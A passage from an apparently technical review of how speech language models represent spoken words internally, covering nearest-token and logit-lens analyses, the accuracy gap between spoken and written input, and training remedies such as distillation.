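Most of the nearest tokens were English, whatever language the speaker used. English tokens made up over 90% in SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal, while Qwen2-Audio also produced many Chinese tokens. In the paper's example, the French sentence "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), the nearest token to "mort" was its translation, "died". The nearest token to "mardi" was "Sunday", which is the wrong day but has a related meaning. The nearest to "Osaka" was the fragment "cal", which fitted no category.

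SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio followed this meaning-based pattern even for languages that their developers left out of the later stages of training. OpenAI trained Whisper both to transcribe foreign speech and to translate it into English, and Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect that the English meanings are left over from that training. When they asked SALMONN to transcribe speech, it sometimes translated it instead, turning "ne marche plus" into "no longer works".

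In Phi-4-Multimodal, the tokens nearest to a word mostly spelled out its sounds using pieces of English. For the French "mari" (husband), they were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". For the Italian "desiderio" (desire), they included "desider", "tidal", "aria" and "io".

The explanation based on Whisper's translation training is plausible, but it relies on a comparison of three models that also differ in their language model, adapter and training data. The method accounts for at most half of the words, and it gives models with short time steps more chances to match, since one spoken word can have nine nearest tokens in Qwen2-Audio and only one in SALMONN.

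Ògúnrèmí and colleagues ran two further tests on the same models, and the results complicate the answer. They trained probes to identify words, and they compared sentence similarities with human ratings on the spoken dataset that Merkx and colleagues built.

| Model | Word probe, encoder | Word probe, adapter | Match with ratings, encoder | Match with ratings, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.3% | 69.7% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
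| SALMONN | 52.9% | 38.8% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12.3% | 32.3% | 0.21 | 0.54 |

In all three models, the adapter's vectors matched the ratings better than the encoder's did. But the vectors from Phi-4-Multimodal, whose nearest tokens reflect sound, matched them far better than those from Qwen2-Audio, whose nearest tokens reflect meaning. Sentences that share words also share sounds, so vectors that encode sounds well can score well on this test. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio's short time steps allow its vectors to include information about the voice, which would lower its score.

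### Is the code the same for every language?

If an adapter turns French into something like English, the spoken "il est mort" and "he died" should end up close together. In *Wave to Interlingua*, Abdullah, Shaik and Klakow (2024) had already looked for such a shared representation in an older kind of system, a model that translates speech in 21 languages directly into English text. Its developers started with a self-supervised encoder and trained it further on translation.

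Abdullah and colleagues averaged the frames of each recording and trained a linear classifier to identify the language. The classifier was 88.6% accurate on the last layer, and 83.4% accurate when given only the middle frame. Training on translation made the language easier to identify, so the encoder was not converting all speech into one language-neutral representation.

They then tested for a weaker kind of agreement. For each German recording, they found the French recording with the nearest vector and checked whether it was the translation. The original self-supervised encoder did this very poorly. The translation encoder did better from about layer 9 of 24, and better still after its adapter. Since both encoders were given the same recordings, names that sound alike in two languages can't explain the whole improvement. They may explain some of it, because retrieval worked better between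 related languages, such as Catalan and French, than between Russian and French.

The sequences a model trains on also matter. In *Cross-Lingual Interleaving for Speech Language Models* (2025), models trained on sequences that mix English and French speech could apply what they had learned in one language to the other, while a model trained on both languages without mixing them could do so only to a limited extent.

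In *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how models represent Wikipedia sentences in 30 languages, each in written and spoken form. They measured similarity with a method related to the canonical correlation analysis that Pasad and colleagues used. In SALMONN and the translation model Seamless, a written sentence usually resembled its written translation in some other language more than a recording of the same sentence. This comparison favored the translation, because Lee and colleagues used the best match among 29 languages. SONAR, whose developers trained it to give speech and text the same vectors, showed the opposite pattern for most languages.

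### From layer to layer

A model's representations of a spoken sentence and its written version grow more alike as they pass through the layers. Lee and colleagues found that their similarity dipped in the first layers and then rose, although in SALMONN it levelled off and fell slightly towards the end. Similarity was lower throughout for languages with little training data.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, compared spoken and written questions in models they trained themselves. They connected Whisper's encoder to four text models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each on 1,604 hours of synthetic speech, one by adjusting all the language model's weights and the other by adjusting only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. For each test question, they averaged the vectors of the spoken version and those of the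 written version at every layer, then compared the two averages.

The cosine similarity rose steadily with depth. The Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, rose too. These results may look contradictory, but cosine similarity depends only on direction. Suppose that in an early layer the written sentence has the vector (1, 0) and the spoken one (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0 and their distance is 1.41. If in a later layer the vectors are (3, 4) and (6, 8), they point the same way, so the cosine similarity is 1, but the distance is now 5. For two vectors of lengths a and b, with an angle θ between them, the distance d follows from

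d² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states for speech and text become more similar in direction but less similar in length. The distance between two vectors also grows when both are scaled up equally, so a growing distance alone does not show that their lengths are moving apart. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have the same length and are 0.63 apart. Multiplying both by ten increases the distance to 6.3, but their lengths remain equal and the angle between them does not change. Hidden states often get longer with depth in language models, which may explain some of the increase in distance.

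The spoken and written versions also match token by token. For each written token, Xiang and colleagues found the most similar spoken vector. The matching vectors occurred in the recording in nearly the same order as the words, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, although the model was given no information in training about which stretch of sound went with which word.

### What speech costs in accuracy

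Researchers call the loss of performance on spoken input the modality gap, but they measure it against different baselines. Xiang and colleagues compare one trained model's performance on written and spoken versions of the same questions. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model's performance on speech with the original text model's performance on text. The second measure therefore includes any ability the model lost while learning to process speech.

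In Xiang and colleagues' eight models, the total loss averaged 25 points on 4,947 questions. About 9 points were already missing when the trained models answered written questions, and the other 16 came from the switch to speech. Cuervo and colleagues averaged six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| System | Accuracy on spoken questions | Points lost on written questions | Points lost on spoken questions |
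|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA (8B) | 52.6% | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| GLM-4-Voice (9B) | 63.4% | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio (7B) | 53.7% | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 76.7% | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Cascade: Whisper, then Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | not applicable | 2.2 |

GLM-4-Voice lost most of its points through forgetting, whereas Qwen2-Audio answered written questions almost as well as before and lost its points on speech. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison using a recovery rate, which is the accuracy on speech as a percentage of the original model's accuracy on text. The figures above give a rate of about 75% for Qwen2-Audio and 94% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

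The cascade lost only 2.2 points, so mistakes in recognising the words explain little of the loss in systems like Qwen2-Audio, at least on these recordings. The type of question matters more. Qwen2-Audio lost 37.1 points on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, but 5.4 on PIQA, which tests common sense about everyday objects.

A single gap figure can also be misleading because it depends on the prompt and the scoring method. Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reported, in *Anatomy of the Modality Gap*, that Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.9 points on four spoken reasoning tasks, but their revised version, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, reports a loss of 12.8 points. In another of their comparisons, MiniCPM-o did better on speech (56.7%) than on text (50.0%), but the scoring program could not read 98 of its 300 written answers, compared with 51 of the spoken ones.

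The gap is also a net figure. On 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only in writing and 107 correctly only in speech.

### Do direction and length explain the loss?

Models whose spoken and written vectors agree better have a smaller gap, as expected if mismatched vectors cause it. Among Xiang and colleagues' LoRA models, average cosine similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap, and a score based on the matched tokens accounted for 81%. The link was weaker when they had adjusted all of a model's weights, with average cosine similarity accounting for 39%.

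This evidence is correlational, and much of the correlation could come from training time. Each data point is a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training. As training went on, similarity rose and the gap shrank. In the smallest LoRA model, the gap fell from 33 points after 2,000 steps to 16 after 10,000. Anything else that improved over the same period would also correlate with the gap.

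To test for a causal role, Xiang and colleagues edited the spoken vectors while the models answered. They either rotated selected vectors to point in the same direction as the matching written ones or scaled them to the same length. They ran eight tests of each edit, covering two models, both kinds of training, and two choices of tokens (the three worst-matched or all the matched ones).

Matching the direction improved accuracy in five tests, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in two. In the best case for LoRA, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 45.75% to 49.19%, still below its 53.16% on written questions. Matching the length improved accuracy in one test and lowered it in seven, which is evidence against length as a cause of the gap.

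The edits to direction require the written question, which weakens them as evidence. Turning a spoken vector towards the written word gives the model part of the correct transcript. One model had taken "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered correctly after the edit, as it might have if someone had corrected the word. Xiang and colleagues also describe cases in which the model had understood the question but got the facts wrong, and the edit corrected the answer. Those cases are better evidence that direction matters for more than recognizing words.

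Hsu and colleagues tried a cruder correction. They shifted and rescaled the spoken vectors entering Qwen2.5-Omni so that each dimension had the same mean and spread as in the written vectors. For example, if a dimension has a mean of 2 and a spread of 4 in speech, but a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in text, a spoken value of 6 becomes (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it fell from 70.2% to 23.0%, about the level of guessing.

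The gap is therefore not a simple offset that you can subtract after training. Qwen2.5-Omni's layers had learned to process speech vectors with their original mean and spread, so changing either afterwards was likely to do damage. The experiment does not rule out training a model to produce more text-like vectors from the start.

### Too many vectors for too few words

Hsu and colleagues propose a different explanation. A spoken word is spread over many vectors that each carry little information, and they argue that this leaves the last layers with too weak a signal to determine an answer.

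One study compared every speech layer with every text layer in Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, using a score that is high when tokens that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. The first speech layers resembled no text layer. Each middle speech layer resembled about six text layers almost equally. On SpeechMMLU, the last speech layer was most like text layer 22 of 28, as if the models had not taken speech through the final processing steps.

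Hsu and colleagues next looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier positions when it computes a new vector. At the position where Qwen2.5-Omni chooses its answer, 8 written tokens received 90% of the attention, while it took 101 spoken tokens to reach the same share. These figures come from the attention component and layer with the largest contrast for each question. When they counted all the components for the revised version, speech typically needed 2.2 times as many tokens as text in the middle layers and 3.7 times as many in the last ones. Part of that difference arises because a recording has more tokens to spread attention over.

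To test whether redundancy does harm, researchers repeated every word in written questions. Accuracy on SpeechMMLU fell from 73.9% with normal text to 67.4% with each word written twice and 51.2% with each word written eight times. This experiment varied redundancy directly, but in text, so the result may not carry over to speech. A question with every word repeated eight times is unlike almost anything in the model's training data, whereas neighbouring speech vectors are not exact copies and the model has seen many of them.

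The revised version contains a more direct test. Hsu and colleagues sharpened the model's attention to the speech in the last six layers and changed nothing else. They raised each weight p to the power 1/0.6 and rescaled the results to keep the same total, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. This widened the difference between the scores of the two possible answers in all four versions of the test. Sharpening the middle layers widened it in only one version, and shuffling the sharpened weights did not widen it in any.

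The edit made the model choose more firmly, so spread-out attention does affect how firmly it chooses. But Hsu and colleagues could not establish that the edit made the model more accurate. They had asked it to answer with the letter X or Y, and swapping which letter stood for which answer often changed the answer it preferred. With spoken questions, its choices agreed across the swap only 60% or 74% of the time, depending on the order of the instructions. Attention was also not clearly more spread out on spoken questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

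The same caution applies to their argument that the model keeps the information but fails to use it. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states identified which of 34 exam subjects a question came from with about 70% accuracy by layer 10, for both speech and text. But recognising that a question is about anatomy takes far less information than answering it.

### What the model learns from

Developers can also look for the cause in training. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) modelled how the language skills of models trained on speech tokens grow with scale, to compare speech with text. They also found that training on simple written stories converted to synthetic speech helped, an early sign that the content of the speech matters as well as its quantity.

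Cuervo and colleagues went on to train many versions of one text model, Qwen2.5-3B, on interleaved speech and text. They varied the training objective, the data and the amount of training, and measured two quantities. Forgetting is how far the trained model's predictions on text have moved from the original model's. Misalignment is how far its predictions after speech differ from its predictions after the same words in text. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities p and q for the next token w:

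KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

Suppose that after the written words "The capital of Italy is" the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and everything else combined 0.2, but after the spoken words these probabilities are both 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be 0 if the two predictions were the same.

Across the models trained on audiobooks and online speech, misalignment accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken questions. After Cuervo and colleagues controlled for misalignment, forgetting explained only about 5% of the remaining variation. These results, like Xiang and colleagues', are correlations across models.

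Cuervo and colleagues varied the training objective to test its effect on misalignment. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next word of the transcript. In distillation, the original text model reads the transcript, and the speech model learns to reproduce the text model's probabilities for every possible next word. On audiobooks and online speech, misalignment grew with more ordinary training but shrank with more distillation, towards an estimated floor of 0.13. When they instead distilled on web text converted to synthetic speech, which covers far more subjects, the estimated floor was 0.04 and accuracy on speech was the highest of all.

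Misalignment alone does not seem to explain the loss. A model given ordinary training on the synthesised web text did better on spoken questions than models with lower misalignment, so wider subject matter seems to help in its own right.

Their remedy, SALAD, starts with distillation on about 142,000 hours of recorded speech. The researchers then sort written web text into 128 topics, measure the misalignment on each, and synthesise extra speech mainly for the worst ones. They sample each topic in proportion to the fifth power of its misalignment, so a topic with twice the misalignment of another is sampled 32 times as often. The extra speech amounts to only 1% of the recorded hours.

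For the model with 3 billion parameters, the second stage raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 65.5% to 76.7%. The same amount of synthetic speech on randomly chosen web text raised it only to 71.9%, so part of the gain came from choosing the topics.

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) lists several later variants of distillation, including one that matches the text model layer by layer, but treats how a model takes in speech as a more basic source of the gap. SALAD's results do not rule out that view. After both stages, its 7-billion-parameter version lost 0.4 points on PIQA but 13.9 on OpenBookQA, where a cascade built on the same text model lost 5.0.

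## Does a speech language model turn speech into text internally?

Xiang and colleagues found that the vectors for a spoken sentence and its written version point in more similar directions in deeper layers. One possible reason is that the model converts the speech into written words before answering, as a cascade does, but without printing a transcript. The logit lens can test this because it shows which written tokens the model would predict from a middle layer's hidden state.

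### The logit lens as a formula

For the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position i, the logit lens gives every token x in the vocabulary a probability:

p(x) = softmax(W · norm(h))ₓ

The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale the state, as the model rescales its final state. This is "norm".
2. Score every token. The matrix W has one row of numbers per token, and a token's score is the sum of the products of its row and the rescaled state.
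3. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This is "softmax".

Suppose a rescaled state is (1, 2) and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with rows (1, 1) for "Italy", (0, 1) for "it" and (1, 0) for a speech token. The scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the lens outputs "Italy" at this position.

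The logit lens can work on middle layers because each layer adds to the state it receives instead of replacing it, so these layers tend to use roughly the format that W takes as input. But W is trained to predict the next token, so the logit lens may give the word that comes next instead of the word at that position. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, has an example from a picture of printed words. At one position, the logit lens gives "potato", while comparison with the model's own text vectors gives "couch".

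### Reading the words from a model that produces speech

Sternberg and colleagues applied the lens to versions of the text models Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 that had been further trained on speech tokens, text and interleaved sequences of both. The vocabulary of these models contains 500 speech tokens as well as text tokens, so the lens can show either kind.

The models were trained only to predict the next token. Each word in an interleaved sequence appears as either speech or text, so training never paired a recording of a word with its spelling. Training still encouraged word recognition indirectly, because a model that identifies the spoken words can better predict the written word that follows. The developers also needed transcripts with word timings to build the sequences.

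Sternberg and colleagues first added up the probability that the lens gives to all text tokens and to all speech tokens. In the Llama-based model, they found three stages:

- In layers 0 to 2, speech tokens dominate.
- In layers 2 to 25, text tokens dominate.
- In layers 26 to 28, speech tokens dominate again, as they must if the model is to continue in speech.

For written input, the readings stayed with text tokens throughout. Because there are far more text tokens than speech tokens, the researchers repeated the count with only the 200 most probable tokens and saw the same pattern. This only partly controls for the imbalance, since most of the top 200 would be text tokens even if the scores were random. Checking whether the readings contain the right words gives better evidence.

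For this, they wrote 282 short prompts with one correct completion, such as "The capital of France is", and synthesised them as speech. They looked for each spoken word in three ways. The first was the logit lens. The second, adapted from *LatentLens*, ran written text through the same model, averaged each word's vectors at each layer, and ranked the words by how similar their averages were to a speech vector. The third was a linear probe trained on 5 million positions of transcribed speech to predict the current word or the next one.

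A word counted as found if it was among the ten best candidates at any of its positions in any layer. A typical word covers six speech tokens, so in a model with 28 layers it has about 170 chances to be found. The table shows the percentage of words found in the Llama-based model, with the average result for 20 control words of similar frequency in brackets. For the logit lens, Sternberg and colleagues plot the control results, which are substantially lower, but do not give the numbers.

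| Method | Current word, prompts | Current word, natural speech | Next word, prompts | Next word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9 | 71.7 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| Similarity to text vectors | 68.1 (14.8) | 40.3 (6.3) | 41.2 (11.3) | 20.0 (6.4) |
| Linear probe | 87.7 (9.3) | 89.4 (8.2) | 30.6 (6.8) | 57.4 (6.7) |

The natural speech consisted of 2,100 recordings from seven collections. The models' training data also drew on five of these collections, so familiarity could have raised the scores. But similarity to text vectors identified the current word most often in the other two, VCTK (76.3%) and Flickr8k (68.3%), which familiarity can't explain. The probe's score for the next word is less reliable, because it reached 70.9% on People's Speech, the collection used to train the probe, and between 39.4% and 57.6% on the other six.

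In 82% of the layers where the logit lens found a written word, the word was readable at no more than two positions. When Sternberg and colleagues checked only a word's last speech token, the share of words found fell from about 62% to 33.9%. At the first token it was 9.2%, which makes sense because the model has received very little of the word by then. Of the words found at least once, 37.7% stayed readable for five or more layers in a row.

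### "The capital of the United Kingdom is"

In one prompt, the model receives the speech tokens for "The capital of the United Kingdom is". While the word "kingdom" is still arriving, the logit lens outputs "king", and later "kingdom". At the end of the prompt, it outputs "London", which is not in the recording.

The reading "king" is the written word that best fits the sound so far, not a sign that the model was processing something about monarchs. Similarly, "white" first appeared as "why", and "Pakistan" began as "pack" and then gained "istan". The readings for "teacher" were "tea", "teach" and "teacher". Some mistakes persisted, as when "lime" became "line". Sternberg and colleagues present these cases as exploratory and did not count how often they occur. They suggest that such temporary misreadings may contribute to the modality gap.

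"London" differs from the other readings because it continues the sentence. The right answer was among the logit lens's top ten candidates for 41.6% of the prompts, compared with 23.9% for the next word within a prompt. The answer is probably easier to find because it is less ambiguous than the next word within a prompt. After "United", for example, a good model should expect both "Kingdom" and "States". The researchers checked whether the model first transcribes and then predicts, but did not find this order consistently.

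*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) reports similar predictions in PersonaPlex, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. When a user asked it to "explain their pros and cons in daily use", the middle layers predicted "own" and "pros" after "their", and "con" and "cons" after "and". PersonaPlex was silent while the user spoke, so its middle layers were predicting the user's words rather than its own. In the last layers, its own output dominated, much as speech tokens return at the end of the Llama-based model. These are only a few examples from one model, but PersonaPlex has a different design, so the effect is less likely to be specific to one way of training.

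### What kind of training produces it

Sternberg and colleagues trained seven versions of Llama 3.2 to find out which factors matter. Some started from the finished text model and others from random weights, and their training data also differed. In the table below, "interleaved" is the share of training tokens that came from mixed sequences. The numbers are the percentages that the logit lens found among the ten best candidates.

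| Starting point | Training data | Current word | Next word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved (the original developers' version) | 61.9 | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| Text model | One-third interleaved | 48.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.1 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
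| Text model | Speech only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never mixed | 5.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Random weights | One-third interleaved | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The written words become readable only when a model starts from a text model and also trains on interleaved speech and text. Models with only one of the two score a few per cent. This may be because the text model already uses vectors for written words, and training on interleaved sequences rewards it for connecting speech to those vectors.

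The collapse at five-sixths is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving leaves the model with too little practice on pure speech and pure text. But the table has one model for each setting, so the collapse could also come from a training run that went wrong for some other reason. The first two rows show that runs can differ a good deal. Both models used a one-third share, but the original developers' version scored 13 points higher on the current word.

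Using only the logit lens for this comparison is also risky. Sternberg and colleagues chose it because it takes little compute and because the three methods had agreed on three models, but all three models had readable text. A model that never saw mixed sequences could still encode the identity of each word in a format that doesn't line up with W, and the lens would miss it. A linear probe on the low-scoring models would show whether the words are absent or just unreadable by the lens.

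Text can also appear inside models with adapters, which have no speech tokens to predict. Billa found much more text inside Ultravox than inside Qwen2-Audio.

### Readable words and factual accuracy

If a model retrieves facts through written words, models with more readable words should know more facts when the question is spoken. Sternberg and colleagues tested this with pairs of spoken statements such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". A model is right if it gives the true statement a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Across their models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the share of current words found by the lens and 0.65 with the share of next words. The reported p-values, 0.0053 and 0.0119, are consistent with a sample of 14 models.

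Sternberg and colleagues describe this as only an association. They did not test whether changing how readable the words are inside a model changes its accuracy. The models that started from random weights also do not fit the pattern, since they had non-zero word scores but little factual knowledge.

The ablation suggests that the models' starting points may also explain why the two measures rise together. A model that starts from a trained text model inherits both its facts and its written vocabulary, while a model that starts from random weights begins with neither. The two measures would then rise together across models even if the readable words played no part in recalling a fact. Comparing only models with the same starting point would rule out this explanation, but with 14 models, very few would be left to compare.

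### Concepts in the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni

Qwen3-Omni has an encoder that feeds audio vectors into a text model, so it resembles Qwen2-Audio more than the models above. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni's 48 layers at the audio positions, while the model processed a recording and a written multiple-choice question. The analysis focused on layers 17 to 38, a range chosen in advance from research on text models.

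Of the four options, the lens's choice was the one whose first token reached the best rank at any audio position in those layers. The audio comes before the question, so the vectors at these positions cannot contain information about the printed options. But some words rank higher than others whatever the recording. To measure this, Fan and colleagues kept the text identical and replaced the recording with another of the same category or with silence. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 140 clips, adjusted for uneven answer positions. Guessing scores 25%.

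| Layers | Real recording | Different recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| 17 to 38 | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| After 38 | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the contribution of the sound is easiest to separate from the effect of the options alone in the middle layers, but this depends on the comparison with silence. The lens did no better on real recordings in the middle layers than in the early ones, while its score on silence fell to chance. Silent clips also have fewer audio positions, so each option has fewer chances of a good rank. The comparison with a different recording is fairer in this respect, and its gap is 9.2 points in the early layers, 7.8 in the middle and 22.6 at the end. This supports the claim that the sound drives the readings, but not that its contribution is easiest to separate in the middle layers.

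The readings are also fairly weak. The right answer's median rank was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens with the real recording, 5,040 with a different one and 26,241 with silence. In clips that Fan and colleagues selected, only 4–30% of audio positions carried the relevant concept, and reading a random position often gave noise.

Fan and colleagues' main example is a clip of a question about which president was forced to resign. Qwen3-Omni's transcription was garbled, and its description mentioned only politics in general. But the lens decoded "water" and "gate" from neighbouring positions in the hidden states, then "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues interpret this as multi-step reasoning that the model never wrote down.

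A simpler interpretation is that the speaker mentioned the Watergate scandal. A gradual transcription would be expected to produce "Water" followed by "gate", as with "king" and "kingdom", and "scandal" was the top reading from the earliest layers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the words may have been spoken even if the model failed to transcribe them. They treat a second clip, about the Kennedy assassination, as weaker evidence because the model did transcribe "the assassination of President John F." The lens then read "Kennedy", the obvious next word.

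### Which language are the readings in?

In English clips, the same concept often appeared in several languages. For example, music appeared as the English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian words for it. Fan and colleagues took the top reading at every audio position in the model's middle layers across 948 clips and excluded readings that were not real words. Of the rest, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

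This is evidence against simple transcription, which should give English words for English speech. But many of the clips contain no speech to transcribe. Music makes up 338 of the 948 clips, and speech makes up only 57 of the smaller set of 140. Chinese readings can also be noise. *LatentLens* reports that the logit lens often gives unrelated Chinese tokens for images. Fan and colleagues found that the Chinese word for music was the top reading somewhere in 30% of music clips but only 6% of the others. This shows that some Chinese readings carry content, but not what share of the 38.5% do.

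Training data may explain the language mix. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), the lens gave Chinese words for "horse", "keyboard" and "door" when the related model Qwen2.5-Omni processed sounds. Selvakumar and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of Chinese text in the base model's training. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same dependence on training language in text models. When Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English text, processed Chinese text, its middle layers favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese original. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese text, English input led to Chinese readings.

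The language of a reading can also depend on the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) tested lenses with an extra component fitted on a collection of texts. Given a Chinese prompt asking a text model for the capital of the United Kingdom, a lens fitted on English texts read a hidden state as "London", while one fitted on Chinese texts read the same state as the city's Chinese name. Across 80 prompts, the two lenses gave different top tokens 51–80% of the time, depending on the layer. This result does not apply directly to the plain logit lens, which has no fitted component, but it does show that a token's language is weak evidence of the language a model computes in.

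### Is the content of the readings used?

To test whether the information at the audio positions matters, Fan and colleagues used activation patching on ten clips that the model answered correctly with the sound and wrongly without it. They copied the hidden states at those positions from the run with sound into the run without it, one range of layers at a time. Patching the early layers restored the right answer for all ten clips, patching the middle layers for nine, and patching the last layers for none. The information needed for the answer had therefore already moved out of the audio positions by the last layers. The patch copies everything in those states, including whatever the lens cannot read, so it does not show that the words the lens can read caused the correct answers.

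Information can also be readable from the hidden states but missing from the model's answer. Selvakumar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni videos with the wrong soundtrack and asked it to describe what it saw and heard. An automatic judge scored the sound descriptions at 23%, while the words read from the hidden states with the lens scored 61.4%. The two scores are not fully comparable, because a long list of candidate words is more likely to include the right sound than a short description is.

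Fan and colleagues looked at 87 trivia questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly when they were written but wrongly when they were spoken. The answer was readable in the model's middle layers for 83% of the written versions and 62% of the spoken ones. Some of the errors on spoken questions therefore arise before the answer becomes readable, and some arise afterwards. Fan and colleagues call their study a qualitative account, and most of its evidence comes from one model and a small set of clips, most of them non-speech sounds.

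### From readable words to a sentence's meaning

The logit lens readings are incomplete even as a transcript. In Sternberg and colleagues' best model, the lens found 61.9% of the words in the prompts. If it had that chance of finding each word independently, it would find all seven words of "The capital of the United Kingdom is" only about 3% of the time. The linear probe found 87.7% of the words, which by the same calculation gives about 40%, so the hidden states carry more of the sentence than the lens shows.

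A complete list of words would still not show that the model had combined them. "London" is the most interesting reading because the answer depends on both "capital" and "United Kingdom", but a model could also reach it by association with the country alone. The prompts allow a test because they include both "The capital of France is" and "The official language of France is". If the lens ranked "Paris" above "French" after the first prompt and below it after the second, the reading would depend on the relation as well as the country. Sternberg and colleagues compared answers with random words of similar frequency, and their test of factual accuracy compared the right answer with a random one from the same category, such as another capital. Neither comparison rules out association with the country alone. Finding where the model combines the two parts requires an intervention such as causal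 tracing.

Wu and colleagues built a stricter control for written sentences. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal description of who did what, in which Eleanor is the seller and Evelyn the recipient. They then swapped the two names in the description, so that it had the same words but no longer matched the sentence. Across 2,233 sentences, the stronger text models' hidden states for a sentence were more similar to those for the matching description than to those for the swapped one. BLOOM, an older model, did little better than chance.

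Their audio experiment had no such control. It compared ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking", and found that in the model SALMONN, a clip's middle-layer states were closer to its own label than to others. A model can pass that test by recognising the source of a sound. A spoken version of the name swap would need recordings of pairs such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and "Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake", where the list of words readable from the model's states would be the same for both sentences.

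## Do a model's answers depend on that internal text?

A model could hold readable words in its middle layers and still compute its answers from something else. To test whether models use those words, Billa compared speech language models with cascades question by question, then deleted text information from the hidden states of two models and checked whether their answers got worse.

### When a transcript is enough

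A cascade has only a transcript to work from, so the comparison is fair only on tasks that a transcript can solve. Billa defines these tasks with mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. With A for the recording, T for its transcript and Y for the right answer, the recording adds

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

If half the clips in a collection are sarcastic and half are sincere, knowing which kind a clip is provides one bit of information. If the tone of voice always reveals the sarcasm and the words never do, I(A; Y) is 1, I(T; Y) is 0, and the recording adds one bit. Knowing which of four equally common topics a news story covers provides two bits. If the words nearly always identify the topic, I(A; Y) and I(T; Y) are both close to 2, and the recording adds almost nothing. A task is text-sufficient when ΔI, the information the recording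 adds to the words, is about zero.

The cascade equivalence hypothesis is that a speech model behaves just like a cascade with the same language model on text-sufficient tasks. Text sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee this, because two systems can receive the same information and use it differently.

Four of the tasks were text-sufficient: sorting news stories into four topics, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, choosing among five answers to a commonsense question, and answering open-ended trivia questions. Billa took 1,000 items from a written dataset for each task and turned them into speech with six synthetic voices. The audio therefore had no useful information that the transcript lacked, except where the recogniser misheard a word. Two other tasks, recognising emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue, depend on the voice as well as the words.

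Whether a transcript is enough also depends on the recogniser. In the speech model study *GSLM2* (2026), a cascade did worse than a text model on some minimal-pair tests, partly because Whisper altered the contrast between the two sentences. This happened mostly in ungrammatical sentences involving inflection or agreement. If someone says "The hospital appreciate Claire" and the recogniser writes "appreciates", the transcript no longer contains the error being tested.

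### Comparing answers one by one

A speech model and a cascade may disagree because they process speech differently or because their language models differ in knowledge and reasoning. To exclude the second cause, Billa compared each speech model with a matched cascade that combined Whisper with the speech model's own language model (Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox). On the commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement score was 0.65 with a cascade built on a different language model and 0.78 with the matched one.

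The score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

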